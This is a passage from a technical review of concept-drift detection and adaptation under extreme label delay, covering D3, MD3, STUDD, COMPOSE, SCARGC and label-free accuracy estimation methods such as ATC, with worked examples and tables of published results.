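Tan and colleagues trained a small neural network to combine the four results, using past detections whose outcomes were known. This raised accuracy to 71.4%, from 57.5% for the best single method, and raised the false alarm rate from 4% to 9%. But drift was present in 12 of the 13 test scenarios, so a rule that always raised an alarm would have been 92% accurate. The training examples also contained the same kinds and sizes of drift as the test, which a company could hardly arrange.

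### D3, a classifier that separates old cases from new

*Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection with a Discriminative Classifier* (Gözüaçık, Büyükçakır and colleagues, 2019) proposed the Discriminative Drift Detector (D3). D3 stores a single window of recent inputs, labels the older ones 0 and the newest ones 1, and trains a logistic regression to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds, the inputs must have changed. D3 measures this success by the AUC (area under the curve), the share of old-new pairs in which the new input gets the higher score. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. By default, D3 raises an alarm at 0.70.

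Suppose the window holds five old payments of $12, $20, $25, $31 and $40 and two new ones of $35 and $60, and the amount is the only feature. The new payments are larger on average, so the classifier gives larger payments a higher score for being new. The $60 payment outranks all five old ones and the $35 payment outranks four, so the new payment ranks higher in 9 of the 10 old-new pairs. The AUC is therefore 0.9, and D3 raises an alarm. If the new payments had been $22 and $33, they would have outranked two and four of the old ones, and the AUC would have been 0.6.

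D3's default window has 100 old cases and 10 new ones. If there is no alarm, D3 drops the 10 oldest cases, waits for 10 more and tests again. After an alarm, it drops the 100 old cases, and the 10 new ones start the next window. A lasting change therefore stops causing alarms once it fills the window. But during a slow drift the old cases change too, so the 10 newest may never look very different from the 100 before them.

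D3 has no significance level. The false alarm rate depends on the AUC threshold and the window sizes together. If old and new cases come from the same distribution and are independent, the AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about

√((100 + 10 + 1)/(12 × 100 × 10)) = 0.096,

so 0.70 is just over two standard deviations away. About 2% of tests will reach it by chance, which works out at one false alarm every 600 cases or so. This assumes that each case gets its score from a classifier trained on other cases. The published pseudocode doesn't mention such a split, and with 50 features, a logistic regression could separate 10 cases from 100 almost perfectly by chance. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes the general difficulty with thresholds: a bad one can make a detector useless, but users usually lack the ground truth they would need to choose a good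 one.

Gözüaçık and colleagues compared D3 with three error-based detectors on four real and four synthetic streams. The detectors were DDM, EDDM (which tracks the number of cases between errors) and ADWIN (which compares error rates in the older and newer parts of an adjustable window). After each alarm, they retrained a decision tree from scratch on the newest cases. D3 gave the highest accuracy on all four real streams and one synthetic stream, and ADWIN did on the other three. On the electricity data, D3 scored 86.7% and ADWIN 81.3%. Over all eight streams, D3's lead was statistically significant against DDM and EDDM but not against ADWIN.

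D3 uses no labels, so it is surprising that it beat three detectors that do, but the design of the test probably explains part of its advantage. Gözüaçık and colleagues chose D3's settings from 175 combinations based on results on these same streams, but ran the other detectors with default settings. The tree also learned from each label immediately after making its prediction, so frequent restarts did little harm. In the electricity data, where each label tends to match the previous one, restarting from a handful of recent cases may help even without drift. If labels arrived five weeks late, D3 would raise its alarm just as early, but the tree would have no labelled cases from after the change to restart from.

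Logistic regression also restricts D3 to detecting roughly linear changes. If medium-sized payments are replaced by equal numbers of small and large ones, the average stays the same and the classifier misses the change. Gözüaçık and colleagues planned to try non-linear classifiers, but *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that D3's performance varies a lot with the pairing of classifier and dataset.

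Two later proposals build on the idea. After an alarm, *SUDS* (2024) retrains the model on the cases that the classifier scored as most clearly new, wherever they are in the window, instead of on the newest cases as a block. The second proposal addresses a weakness that matters for fraud. A single classifier for the whole window can miss a change in a small group because the large groups dominate its score. *Learning Unbiased Cluster Descriptors for Interpretable Imbalanced Concept Drift Detection* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ICD3, which divides the inputs into clusters of any size, trains a separate classifier to recognise each cluster, and monitors each one independently. An alarm then also shows where the change is, but a bank with 50 clusters must again run 50 tests.

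### MD3, a count of uncertain cases

Sethi and Kantardzic's Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3) uses the deployed model to test for drift. A change far from the decision boundary rarely alters predictions, so MD3 counts only the cases close to the boundary. Some classifiers, such as support vector machines, define a margin, which is a strip on either side of the boundary, and MD3 counts the cases inside it. For other classifiers, MD3 trains a group of models on different random subsets of the features. It then counts a case if the group's average probabilities for the two classes differ by no more than 0.5, so that neither class gets more than 75%.

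The margin density, MD, is the share of recent cases in the margin. MD3 updates it with each new case:

MD_t = λ·MD_{t−1} + (1 − λ)·S_t,

where S_t is 1 if the case is in the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ = (N − 1)/N for a chosen window size N. The detector doesn't need to store past cases, only this running value and a reference taken from the training data. To get the reference, it splits the training data into five parts, trains on four, measures the density on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has had its turn. The five results give a mean and a standard deviation. If they are 10% and 1.5 points, and the user sets the sensitivity at two standard deviations, MD3 raises an alarm when the density goes above 13% or below 7%. The sensitivity setting controls the false alarm rate only loosely, because a standard deviation estimated from five numbers is imprecise.

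The method works best if the model spreads its reliance over many features. When some of these drift, they conflict with the rest and more cases become uncertain. Sethi and Kantardzic show this with 20 artificial features, of which the first five are useless for classification. They shifted one class's values on more and more features and recorded when each measure first reacted. A distance between input distributions reacted to the first useless feature. The model's average uncertainty reacted at the sixth feature and the margin density at the eleventh, just before the actual error rose at the twelfth. In another simulation, however, the data moved right past the margin, and the error rate rose by 50 percentage points while the margin density hardly changed. They consider such a drastic shift rare in practice.

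For a more realistic test, they took six ordinary datasets and, halfway through each, shuffled a quarter of the features for one class. When they shuffled the most informative features, both versions of MD3 detected all six changes, with one false alarm each. When they shuffled the least informative features, which did no harm, MD3 raised no alarms, while HDDDM, a detector that compares histograms of the inputs, raised 12. This is good evidence that MD3 can ignore irrelevant changes, but every change in the experiment affected the inputs, so the results can't show how often real drift does.

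On four security streams (two of spam, one of phishing sites and one of network intrusions), the two versions of MD3 averaged 90.3% and 90.7% accuracy. A detector with access to every label averaged 91.6%, and a model that was never updated averaged 72.8%. MD3 requested labels for about 11% of the cases and HDDDM for 19%. These are large reductions in labeling, but each stream had only one or two confirmed drifts, so the figures are based on few events.

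Cloudera Fast Forward Labs ran a longer simulation on about 495,000 forest-cover records, shuffling features at three points. It compared three ways of monitoring the model's outputs, using windows of 35,000 cases and retraining after every alarm. The standard for accuracy was a model retrained at every window, 13 times in total.

| What the detector compared | Alarms | Labels requested | Drifts missed | Accuracy compared with retraining every window |
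|---|---|---|---|---|
| All confidence scores, by Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 13 | 99% | 0 | The same |
| Share of cases in the margin, by chi-squared test | 10 | 77% | 0 | Less than 1 point lower |
| Margin density, with a limit of one standard deviation | 5 | 42% | 3 | About 2 points lower |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm at every window, even when nothing had been shuffled since the previous window. With windows this large, a gap of about 1 percentage point is significant at the 5% level. The scores for the old window also came from several models, each trained on part of that window, while the scores for the new window came from a single model. This difference alone could produce a small gap. The margin methods raised fewer alarms, but the one that saved the most labels missed three drifts, and widening its limit to two standard deviations raised that number to seven.

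### STUDD, a second model that imitates the first

Cerqueira and colleagues' method, STUDD, uses the disagreement between two models as a substitute for the error rate. One is the deployed model, called the teacher, and the other is a student trained to reproduce the teacher's predictions on the teacher's own training inputs. Both models then predict every new case. The student should usually match the teacher on familiar inputs, but they are more likely to disagree on unfamiliar ones, because the student's training included no examples of how the teacher handles such inputs.

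Each disagreement counts as an error by the student, so an ordinary error-based detector can use it without true labels. Cerqueira and colleagues use the Page-Hinkley test, which keeps a running sum of how far each result exceeds the average so far, minus a small allowance. It raises an alarm when the sum climbs a set distance above its lowest point. The allowance and the distance determine the false alarm rate. After an alarm, the system requests labels for the latest 500 or 1,000 cases and trains a new teacher and student on them.

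The 19-stream comparison measured accuracy by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with the true labels and 1 for perfect agreement. Among ten methods, where rank 1 is best, STUDD ranked 6.97 on average, a model that was never updated ranked 7.82, and an error-based detector with immediate labels ranked 4.34. STUDD used fewer labels than any other method that could update its model. On a stream of movement data from sensors people carried, it beat the error-based detector, with a kappa of 0.45 against 0.41, and used labels for about 4% of the cases instead of 6%. On a stream of flying insects with abrupt drift, the two tied at 0.79 with the same number of labels, while the model without updates scored 0.56.

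On seven of the streams, STUDD had the same kappa and label use as the model without updates, so it apparently never raised an alarm. Some of these streams needed no alarm, including one where the original model was already perfect. But on bicycle rentals, STUDD scored 0.02 and the error-based detector 0.31, and on credit scoring, STUDD scored 0.10 and the detector 0.24. STUDD therefore uses few labels partly because it misses drift.

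Cerqueira and colleagues also varied how many labels the error-based detector received and how late they came. When half of all labels were available, STUDD did worse than the error-based detector even if those labels came 4,000 cases late. STUDD compared better as the share of available labels fell towards 1%, and the length of the delay mattered less. This fits the view that late labels only slow adaptation, and suggests that label-free detectors are most useful when labels are missing altogether. In all these runs, though, the labels for retraining came promptly on request.

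### What happens after an alarm

MD3 is designed to tolerate false alarms, which critics usually say make up most of the alarms from label-free detectors. When the margin density leaves its normal range, MD3 requests labels for the next N cases and measures the model's accuracy on them. If accuracy has fallen by more than the chosen number of standard deviations, the system retrains on those labels. Otherwise it discards them and keeps the old model. A false alarm therefore uses up N labels but leaves the model intact, whereas in D3's published tests a false alarm erases what the model has learned.

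This may be worthwhile for the bank. If it accepted the 18 false alarms a year from the earlier example and checked 500 payments each time, it would need 9,000 extra labels a year, which investigators could obtain by phoning cardholders. Sethi and Kantardzic warn against relying on this too heavily, because experts who keep finding nothing wrong will start to ignore the alarms, and an attacker could trigger them deliberately to use up the labelling budget.

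MD3's published algorithm updates the reference density only after a confirmed drift. If a harmless change in customers' habits permanently puts more payments in the margin, the density stays out of range, and the system requests another batch of labels as soon as it has finished with the last. Also updating the reference after a false alarm would prevent this, but would risk accepting the early stage of a harmful change as normal.

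The reply also works only if someone can supply labels on request. A reader can judge a tweet in seconds, and a cardholder can confirm a payment by phone, but a lender has to wait until its loans fall due to find out whether they default. After an alarm, the lender can still inspect the applications and may find a broken data feed or a new kind of customer, but it can't yet tell whether the model's predictions have become less accurate.

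## The view that classes can be followed from a few early labels

Even with the best label-free detector, a system needs new labels after an alarm, and under extreme verification latency none are available. Some researchers argue that a model can still adapt if the data change slowly. The initial labels show where each class lies among the inputs. If the next batch contains a group of cases in nearly the same place, that group is probably the same class, slightly moved. The model can label the group itself, use it to find the class in the following batch, and repeat this indefinitely.

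Following classes from a few early labels relies on the gradual-drift assumption that each class moves so little between batches that its region at one step overlaps its region at the next. Fahy and Yang (2023) explain in *An Evolving Population Approach to Data-Stream Classification with Extreme Verification Latency* that, under this assumption, P(Y|X) can change only if P(X) changes too. The model can therefore follow real drift only if the input distribution also changes visibly.

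### COMPOSE

Dyer, Capo and Polikar (2014), in *COMPOSE*, proposed a method that processes each batch in four steps:

1. The system combines the cases that already have labels with the new unlabelled batch and runs a semi-supervised learner on both. In the main tests, this learner divided the cases into clusters and gave each cluster the majority label of the labelled cases in it.
2. For each class, the system draws a tight boundary around the cases, called an α-shape. It joins neighbouring points into triangles (or their equivalents in higher dimensions) and discards the largest ones, so the shape can have holes and separate pieces.
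3. It peels layers of triangles off the outside until only a core of cases remains.
4. The core cases, with the labels from step 1, become the labelled data for the next batch.

Only the first batch has true labels, and the model produces all the later ones. COMPOSE keeps the cases at the core of each class because the class may shift in any direction, rotate, expand or shrink, and its core is the part most likely to lie inside its next position. Cases near the edge may also lie inside another class, where their labels would cause errors in the next round.

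Dyer and colleagues tested COMPOSE on artificial data that drifted over 100 steps, with labels for 5% of the first batch. Its accuracy stayed close to that of an ideal classifier that knew the true distributions at every step. It also followed a class that split into separate groups that later merged.

### SCARGC, APT and LEVELIW

Souza, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Data Stream Classification Guided by Clustering on Nonstationary Environments*, proposed SCARGC, which passes labels between whole clusters. Umer and Polikar (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Extreme Verification Latency Learning Algorithms*, describe how it works:

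1. The system trains a classifier on the initial labelled data and divides those data into k clusters, each belonging to one class. The user chooses k.
2. As new cases arrive, the classifier predicts their labels and the system stores them in a pool.
3. When the pool reaches a set size, the system divides it into k new clusters.
4. Each new cluster takes the label of the earlier cluster whose centre is nearest.
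5. The system retrains the classifier on the pool with these labels and starts a new pool.

The earliest method of this kind was Krempl's Arbitrary Sub-Population Tracker (APT), from 2011. APT treats each class as a mixture of groups, each moving steadily in a straight line, and matches every new case to an earlier one. All the groups must be present at the start, so APT lost track in the test where a class split.

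*LEVELIW* (Umer, Polikar and Frederickson, 2017) replaced the geometry with importance weighting. For each new batch, it trains on the previous batch and gives more weight to cases in regions where the new batch has more data. This corrects for a change in P(X) but assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same between batches.

### Two classes on a line

Suppose a sensor on a machine reads about 10 when the machine is healthy and about 20 when it is faulty. The two states are equally common, and every reading is within 1.2 of its class's centre. The initial model puts the dividing line at 15.

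As the sensor wears, all its readings rise by 2 per batch. In the next batch, the clusters are centred on 12 and 22. The one at 12 is 2 away from the old healthy centre and 8 away from the old faulty one, so SCARGC labels it healthy. The one at 22 is nearest to the old faulty centre, so SCARGC labels it faulty. After five batches the centres are 20 and 30, and SCARGC has moved the dividing line to 25. A model that was never updated would classify every healthy machine as faulty.

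In a second scenario, healthy readings rise by 2 per batch while faulty ones fall by 2, and the tracker does this:

| Batch | True healthy centre | True faulty centre | Cluster labelled healthy | Cluster labelled faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| 4 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

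The classes cross between batches 2 and 3. The healthy cluster is now at 16, exactly where the faulty one was, so the model labels it faulty and labels the faulty cluster healthy. By batch 5, the model misclassifies every machine.

No label-free detector would reveal the swap. The readings in batch 5 have the same distribution as those in batch 0, and the model separates them just as cleanly. A count of uncertain cases, such as MD3's, would rise while the classes were close together. But the unlabelled data would be the same if the classes had approached each other and then turned back, in which case the tracker's labels would be correct. A method that extends each class's past motion, as APT does, would label the classes correctly if they crossed but wrongly if they turned back.

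Sarnelle, Sanchez and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Limited and Gradual Concept Drift Assumption*, give a measure of how close a tracker is to this kind of failure. For each class j, they compare how far its new cases are from its own old core and from the nearest rival's:

risk = max over j of D(new j, old j) / min over i ≠ j of D(new j, old i),

where D is a distance between two groups of cases. Tracking should work while the risk is well below 1. Using the distance between centres, it is 2/8 = 0.25 at the first step of the wearing-sensor example. If two classes a distance h apart each move d towards the other, the risk is d/(h − d), which reaches 1 when d is half the gap. In simulations, COMPOSE's accuracy did collapse at about that point. In the crossing example, the classes are 2 apart in batch 2 and each moves by 2, so the limit is far behind. Slower movement doesn't avoid the problem,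 because the gap between two classes that cross on a line must at some stage shrink to less than twice the step.

The measure is useful for checking a method on old data, but it can't serve as an alarm in this setting because computing it requires the true labels of the new cases.

### Comparing the methods

Umer and Polikar compared seven versions of these methods on 15 streams. Fourteen were synthetic, mostly with two features. The fifteenth contained the typing rhythms of four people entering the same password, and the task was to identify the typist. The comparison included SCARGC, LEVELIW and two faster versions of COMPOSE. One replaces α-shapes with Gaussian mixtures, and the other, FAST COMPOSE, skips the core step and carries every case forward. It also included MClassification, which adds each new case to the nearest of many small labelled clusters and shifts that cluster's centre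 slightly towards the case. They left out APT because it was too slow.

The table gives the mean and lowest of the published accuracies. It also gives run times for a synthetic stream (200,000 cases, 5 features) and for the typing data (1,600 cases, 10 features).

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Lowest accuracy (%) | Seconds, synthetic stream | Seconds, typing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSE, α-shapes | 93.5 | 84.3 | 2,138 | 31,762 |
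| COMPOSE, Gaussian mixtures | 94.4 | 87.2 | 16 | 2.0 |
| FAST COMPOSE | 94.3 | 85.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| SCARGC, nearest neighbour | 93.7 | 83.6 | 849 | 0.8 |
| SCARGC, support vector machine | 93.5 | 83.4 | 266 | 0.7 |
| MClassification | 90.9 | 62.5 | 978 | 6.6 |
| LEVELIW | 80.8 | 24.1 | 177 | 2.3 |

The computation required for α-shapes grows exponentially with the number of features, which is why the original COMPOSE took almost nine hours on the small typing dataset. FAST COMPOSE matches its accuracy in about a second, so the core step that gave the method its name seems to add little accuracy on these streams.

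Umer and Polikar found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between any of the methods. This is surprising given LEVELIW's low mean, but LEVELIW did very well on some streams and failed where classes overlapped heavily as they moved, which changes P(Y|X) and breaks its main assumption. On one four-class stream it scored 24.1%, about the same as guessing.

COMPOSE and SCARGC achieved accuracies above 90% with labels only at the start, but Umer and Polikar had given them the best number of clusters, k, for each stream. They also tested the methods with k off by one. On the same four-class stream, COMPOSE scored 92.3% with four clusters, 25.1% with three and 22.8% with five. On a five-class stream, SCARGC fell from 92.8% to 2.2% when k was one too low, which is far worse than guessing and suggests that most of the labels had moved to the wrong clusters. An extra cluster did little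 harm on some streams with well-separated classes. LEVELIW, which doesn't use k, was much less sensitive to its own main setting. Umer and Polikar attribute the other methods' success with overlapping classes to the information that k gives them. A working system could estimate k from the initial labels, but it couldn't check the estimate later.

### Newer methods

Fahy and Yang's method represents each class by a population of small spheres and doesn't need the number of clusters to be specified. A sphere gains fitness for every case that falls inside it and loses some after each batch. If a case falls inside spheres from different classes, the fitness of those spheres drops to zero. A genetic algorithm then selects the fittest spheres in each class, combines their positions and makes small random changes, so the population moves to where the data now are.

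They compared it with previously published scores for COMPOSE, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The new method scored higher on six of ten streams, including 0.97 against 0.67 on one with three features. It scored lower on the typing data (0.76 against 0.85) and on a stream of two interlocking, rotating gear shapes. On the two hardest streams, where four classes repeatedly collide, it scored only 0.32 and 0.33. Its fitness rule is weak on these streams because a sphere gains fitness for recognising cases whether or not it labels them correctly. A sphere that moves into another class's region can therefore keep gaining fitness if that class's own spheres have already left.

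Arostegi, Bilbao and colleagues (2024) made much more progress on those collisions with *AiGAS-dEVL*. Their method summarises each batch as a network of about 100 or more points, which can follow irregular shapes, and labels each point by a vote among its nearest neighbours in the previous network. It then matches the old points to the new ones, finds the rotation and shift that best map one set onto the other, and applies the same motion again to predict where the classes will be in the next batch. A forerunner, *Concept tracking and adaptation for drifting data streams under extreme verification latency* (2018), also predicted motion, but Umer and Polikar left it out of their comparison because it showed no significant improvement over existing methods.

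On 17 streams with labels for the first 5% of cases, the 2024 method had an average F1 of 0.924, against 0.734 for COMPOSE, 0.675 for LEVELIW and 0.585 for a model that never updated. Almost half of its lead over COMPOSE came from the two streams with four colliding classes, where it scored 0.968 and 0.919 and COMPOSE scored about 0.2. In the first stream, the classes circle a common centre, so a single rotation describes the motion of all four. The method fits one motion to all the points together, so it could not predict the motion of two classes heading towards each other, as in the sensor example. Its accuracy also dropped when classes suddenly reversed direction.

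On the second of those streams, Umer and Polikar's COMPOSE scored 92% with the right number of clusters. The two studies use different measures, but that hardly explains the gap between 92% and an F1 of 0.2. Umer and Polikar also matched the length of each batch to the stream's steps of drift, while Arostegi and colleagues divided every stream into 100 equal batches and took COMPOSE's settings from earlier work. These choices probably explain most of the difference. If so, the same method can do very well or fail on the same data, depending on settings that nobody could tune without labels.

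### How realistic is gradual drift?

Dyer and colleagues defend the assumption because most natural phenomena, apart from catastrophic failures, change gradually. A sensor wears out over months, and a population ages over decades. Souza and colleagues identify sensors and robotics as areas where new labels are especially expensive. In these applications, following the classes may be the only way to adapt.

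The methods need the change between batches to be small relative to the distance between classes, so slow change in the world is not enough by itself. Hourly data may meet this condition where yearly data from the same sensor would not. The classes must also form separate groups.

The few tests on real data give mixed support:

- **Typing rhythm.** People's typing changes slowly, and most of the trackers in Umer and Polikar's study identified 84–91% of entries correctly. In the comparison by Arostegi and colleagues, a model that never updated had an F1 of 0.727, COMPOSE 0.850 and their own method 0.880. But a plain classifier retrained on a sliding window of its own predictions reached 0.952, so adapting helped and elaborate tracking did not.
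- **Traffic camera.** The task was to tell whether a junction was busy or empty over two weeks of changing light and weather. All four methods that Umer and Polikar tried reached about 76%, on data where always choosing the more common answer would score 58.5%. They did not report a model without updates, so the contribution of tracking is unclear.
- **Weather.** Dyer and colleagues gave COMPOSE 18 labelled days from the first year of a 50-year record and asked it to identify rainy days. They found it competitive with a method that received every label. When Umer and Polikar ran FAST COMPOSE and three other methods on these data, all four put every day in the same class and scored 69%, simply because 69% of days were dry. They called the results inconclusive.
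- **Electricity prices.** Sarnelle and colleagues found that COMPOSE averaged about 65% until an abrupt change around the twentieth of 55 batches, then 45% for the rest of the stream. Always predicting a fall in price would have scored 58%.

Card fraud looks like a poor candidate for tracking classes from early labels, because thieves can change their methods suddenly and frauds are a tiny minority scattered among legitimate payments. Umer and Polikar found that trackers perform poorly even when classes are only moderately imbalanced.

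### Errors that feed on the model's own labels

Kuncheva and Sánchez's classifiers also learned from their own predicted labels, but they corrected each one when the true label arrived. Under extreme verification latency, predicted labels are never corrected, so a classifier can base its next label on a wrong one.

A few wrong labels in a cluster don't spread, because the majority outvotes them. In one simulation by Sarnelle and colleagues, a class moved more than halfway towards another class's old position and then went back. COMPOSE's accuracy fell to 57% and returned to 100% as the classes separated. But when a whole cluster gets the wrong label, the vote preserves the error. Arostegi and colleagues warn that after a long collision between classes, such a mismatch can "propagate catastrophically" through the rest of the stream.

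Even a small risk of swapping labels adds up over time. If two classes have a 1% chance of swapping labels at each step, the probability that the labels are correct after 100 steps is (1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2, or about 57%. This includes cases where a later swap undid an earlier one.

Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that COMPOSE can't follow a sudden switch of labels while the inputs stay the same, as when the reader of property news buys a house. COMPOSE also needs labels to identify a new class. In their test with a third class, it received labels for some of that class's cases when the class appeared. Without them, it would have had to assign all of that class's cases to existing classes. Fahy and Yang's spheres at least allow a case to be flagged as unrecognised, though it may be noise or belong to a new class or an old class that has moved too far.

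COMPOSE can use true labels whenever they arrive, by adding them to the core cases for the next batch. Very few labels would be enough to expose a complete swap of the classes. If the model labels every healthy machine faulty and every faulty machine healthy, an engineer who inspects five machines will find it wrong about all five.

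## The view that accuracy can be estimated without labels

An engineer who inspects five machines learns how accurate the model is now. A label-free detector such as D3 shows only that the inputs have changed, which may not make the model less accurate. Some researchers therefore argue for monitoring accuracy itself, which they say can be estimated from unlabelled cases. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) want an alarm that goes off when a change in the inputs makes the model worse and stays silent otherwise. With such an alarm, a lender could learn that its model was failing without waiting for the loans to fall due.

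The main methods use old labeled cases to learn how something observable, such as the model's confidence, relates to its errors, and then apply that relation to new cases. Each method therefore depends on the relation staying the same.

### Average confidence

Most classifiers compute a probability for each possible answer and choose the answer with the highest one. That probability is the model's confidence. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, so the expected number of right answers is the sum of the confidences. Dividing by the number of cases gives the estimate

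accuracy ≈ (1/n) · Σ_i max_y p(y|x_i).

Suppose the bank's model classifies five payments with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.55. Their average is 0.80, so the estimated accuracy is 80%.

The method assumes the model is still calibrated on the new cases. Suppose the first two payments are small supermarket purchases that the model classifies as honest, and thieves now make half of all such purchases. The model's confidences stay the same, so the estimate is still 80%, but the expected accuracy has fallen to (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.85 + 0.75 + 0.55)/5 = 63%.

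Even under milder changes, calibration on old data carries over only partly. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) compared estimated with true accuracy on many shifted datasets. On new collections of images for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, average confidence differed from true accuracy by 18.1 percentage points. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen on old labelled data, reduced this error to 6.0 points. On satellite images, it reduced the error from 33.5 to 12.8 points.

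A single constant may also suit some classes better than others. For the bank, it would mostly fit honest payments, because they far outnumber fraudulent ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) proposes MOVAL, which calibrates each class separately and estimates accuracy better for models trained on unbalanced classes.

### A threshold fitted on old labels

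Garg and colleagues' own method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), doesn't need calibrated confidences. It finds a threshold t at which the share of old cases with confidence below t equals the model's error rate on those cases:

P_old(confidence < t) = error rate on old cases.

The estimated error rate on new cases is then the share whose confidence falls below the same threshold, P_new(confidence < t). The method can also replace confidence with entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the answers.

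Suppose the bank's model was wrong on 20% of old payments, and 20% of its old answers had a confidence below 0.80. ATC's threshold is then 0.80. Two of the five new payments above have a confidence below that, so ATC estimates accuracy at 60%, whereas average confidence gave 80%.

The number of old cases below the threshold equals the number of errors, so the right answers below it are equal in number to the wrong answers above it. These two groups cancel out, and ATC relies on them continuing to do so. The thieves' switch to supermarket purchases breaks this balance because it adds wrong answers above the threshold and nothing below it. Garg and colleagues give an artificial example in which narrowing the range of one feature is enough to make ATC overestimate accuracy.

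The table shows how far, on average, three methods' estimates were from the true accuracy, in percentage points. The disagreement method compares two separately trained copies of the model. In the last four rows, each class combines several kinds of object, and the new images show either the kinds the model trained on or other kinds from the same class.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC with entropy |
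|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new collections | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificially corrupted | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, same kinds | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC gave the most accurate estimates in every row, and some were accurate enough for practical use. But its errors roughly doubled or tripled when the test data contained kinds of object missing from the training data. The rules linking inputs to correct answers stayed the same in all these tests, so new kinds of input alone can make ATC's estimates worse. Accuracy would be at least as hard to estimate on a new kind of fraud.

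### Correcting for changed class frequencies

Sometimes drift mainly changes how common each class is. More patients have pneumonia in January than in August, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses this example to introduce label shift, in which P(Y) changes but P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each class, does not. Label shift is a kind of real drift, because the same X-ray is more likely to mean pneumonia during an outbreak.

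If P(X|Y) is fixed, the model makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before. The old labelled cases show these rates in the form of a confusion matrix C, whose entry C_ij is the share of class j cases that get answer i. The share of new cases that get answer i is then

q(answer i) = Σ_j C_ij · q(class j).

The left side is observable and C is known, so there is one equation and one unknown frequency for each class. Solving the system gives the new class frequencies, which together with C give the new accuracy.

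Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 2% of those without it. In August, 1% of patients have pneumonia and the model's accuracy is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 97.8%. In January it flags 9.8% of patients. If q is the new share with pneumonia, then

0.80q + 0.02(1 − q) = 0.098,

so q is 10%. The accuracy is now 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.98 = 96.2%.

The model's predictions must depend on the true class, though the model doesn't have to be calibrated or even particularly accurate. The calculation above divides by 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78, the difference between the rates at which the model flags sick and healthy patients. If it flagged 10% of sick patients and 9% of healthy ones, the divisor would be 0.01, and a sampling error of half a percentage point in the share flagged would become an error of 50 percentage points in q. If the two rates were equal, the system would have no unique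 solution. Every class in the new data must also have appeared in the old data.

A new strain of pneumonia that looks different on X-rays would make the method's estimates wrong. Suppose the model now flags only 40% of patients with pneumonia, and 10% of all patients have it. The model flags 5.8% of all patients, so the method gives estimates of 4.9% for the share with pneumonia and 97.1% for accuracy. The true accuracy is 92.2%. The bank has the same problem when thieves change their tactics, because the distribution of inputs among frauds changes.

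Two later methods also assume that P(X|Y) is fixed. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) presents a method for detecting a change in class frequencies as cases arrive, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes another way to estimate those frequencies.

Other methods make different assumptions. Importance weighting, which LEVELIW uses for training, can also estimate accuracy by scoring the model on the weighted old cases. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that this requires P(Y|X) to stay the same. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares the detector's outputs with the class frequencies in the training data. Most of its estimates were within 10 points of the true error rate, and they were less sensitive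 than average confidence to shifts in the detector's outputs. But the method presumably fails when class frequencies change, which is the situation that Lipton and colleagues' correction handles. Users have to know which kind of change they face, since Garg and colleagues prove that no method works for every kind.

### Disagreement between separately trained models

A bank could train its fraud model twice on the same data, with different random starting points, and count how often the two copies give different answers. If each copy is wrong on 10% of payments, the disagreement rate could range from 0%, if they make the same mistakes, to 20%, if they never err on the same payment. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports that in practice the disagreement rate nearly equals the error rate, so here it would be about 10%. This also held on many, but not all, kinds of shifted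 data.

Calibration can explain why two copies of a model disagree as often as a single copy is wrong, provided it holds for all possible copies as a group. Suppose 80% of copies would call a certain kind of payment fraudulent, and 80% of such payments are fraudulent. Two random copies disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. One random copy is wrong if it calls a fraudulent payment honest (0.8 × 0.2) or an honest payment fraudulent (0.2 × 0.8), which also adds up to 32%.

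The method fails when the copies share a mistake. If both learned from old data that small supermarket purchases are honest, they will agree that every theft of that kind is honest, and the method will not detect the errors. The disagreement method missed the true accuracy by 17.9 points on Amazon reviews, where Garg and colleagues had fine-tuned a pre-trained language model. The copies' shared starting point may have made their mistakes too similar. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also notes doubts about whether the group of copies stays calibrated as disagreement grows.

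A refinement measures how often the two models in each of many pairs disagree on old and new data. Across pairs, disagreement on the new data often rises linearly with disagreement on the old data, and the error rates follow the same line. If the line is (new rate) = 1.5 × (old rate) + 2 points, a model with 10% error on old data should have 17% on new data. Fitting the line requires no new labels. But *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) proves, for a simple type of model, that the pattern can hold or fail depending on the size of the models and which sources of randomness the paired models share.

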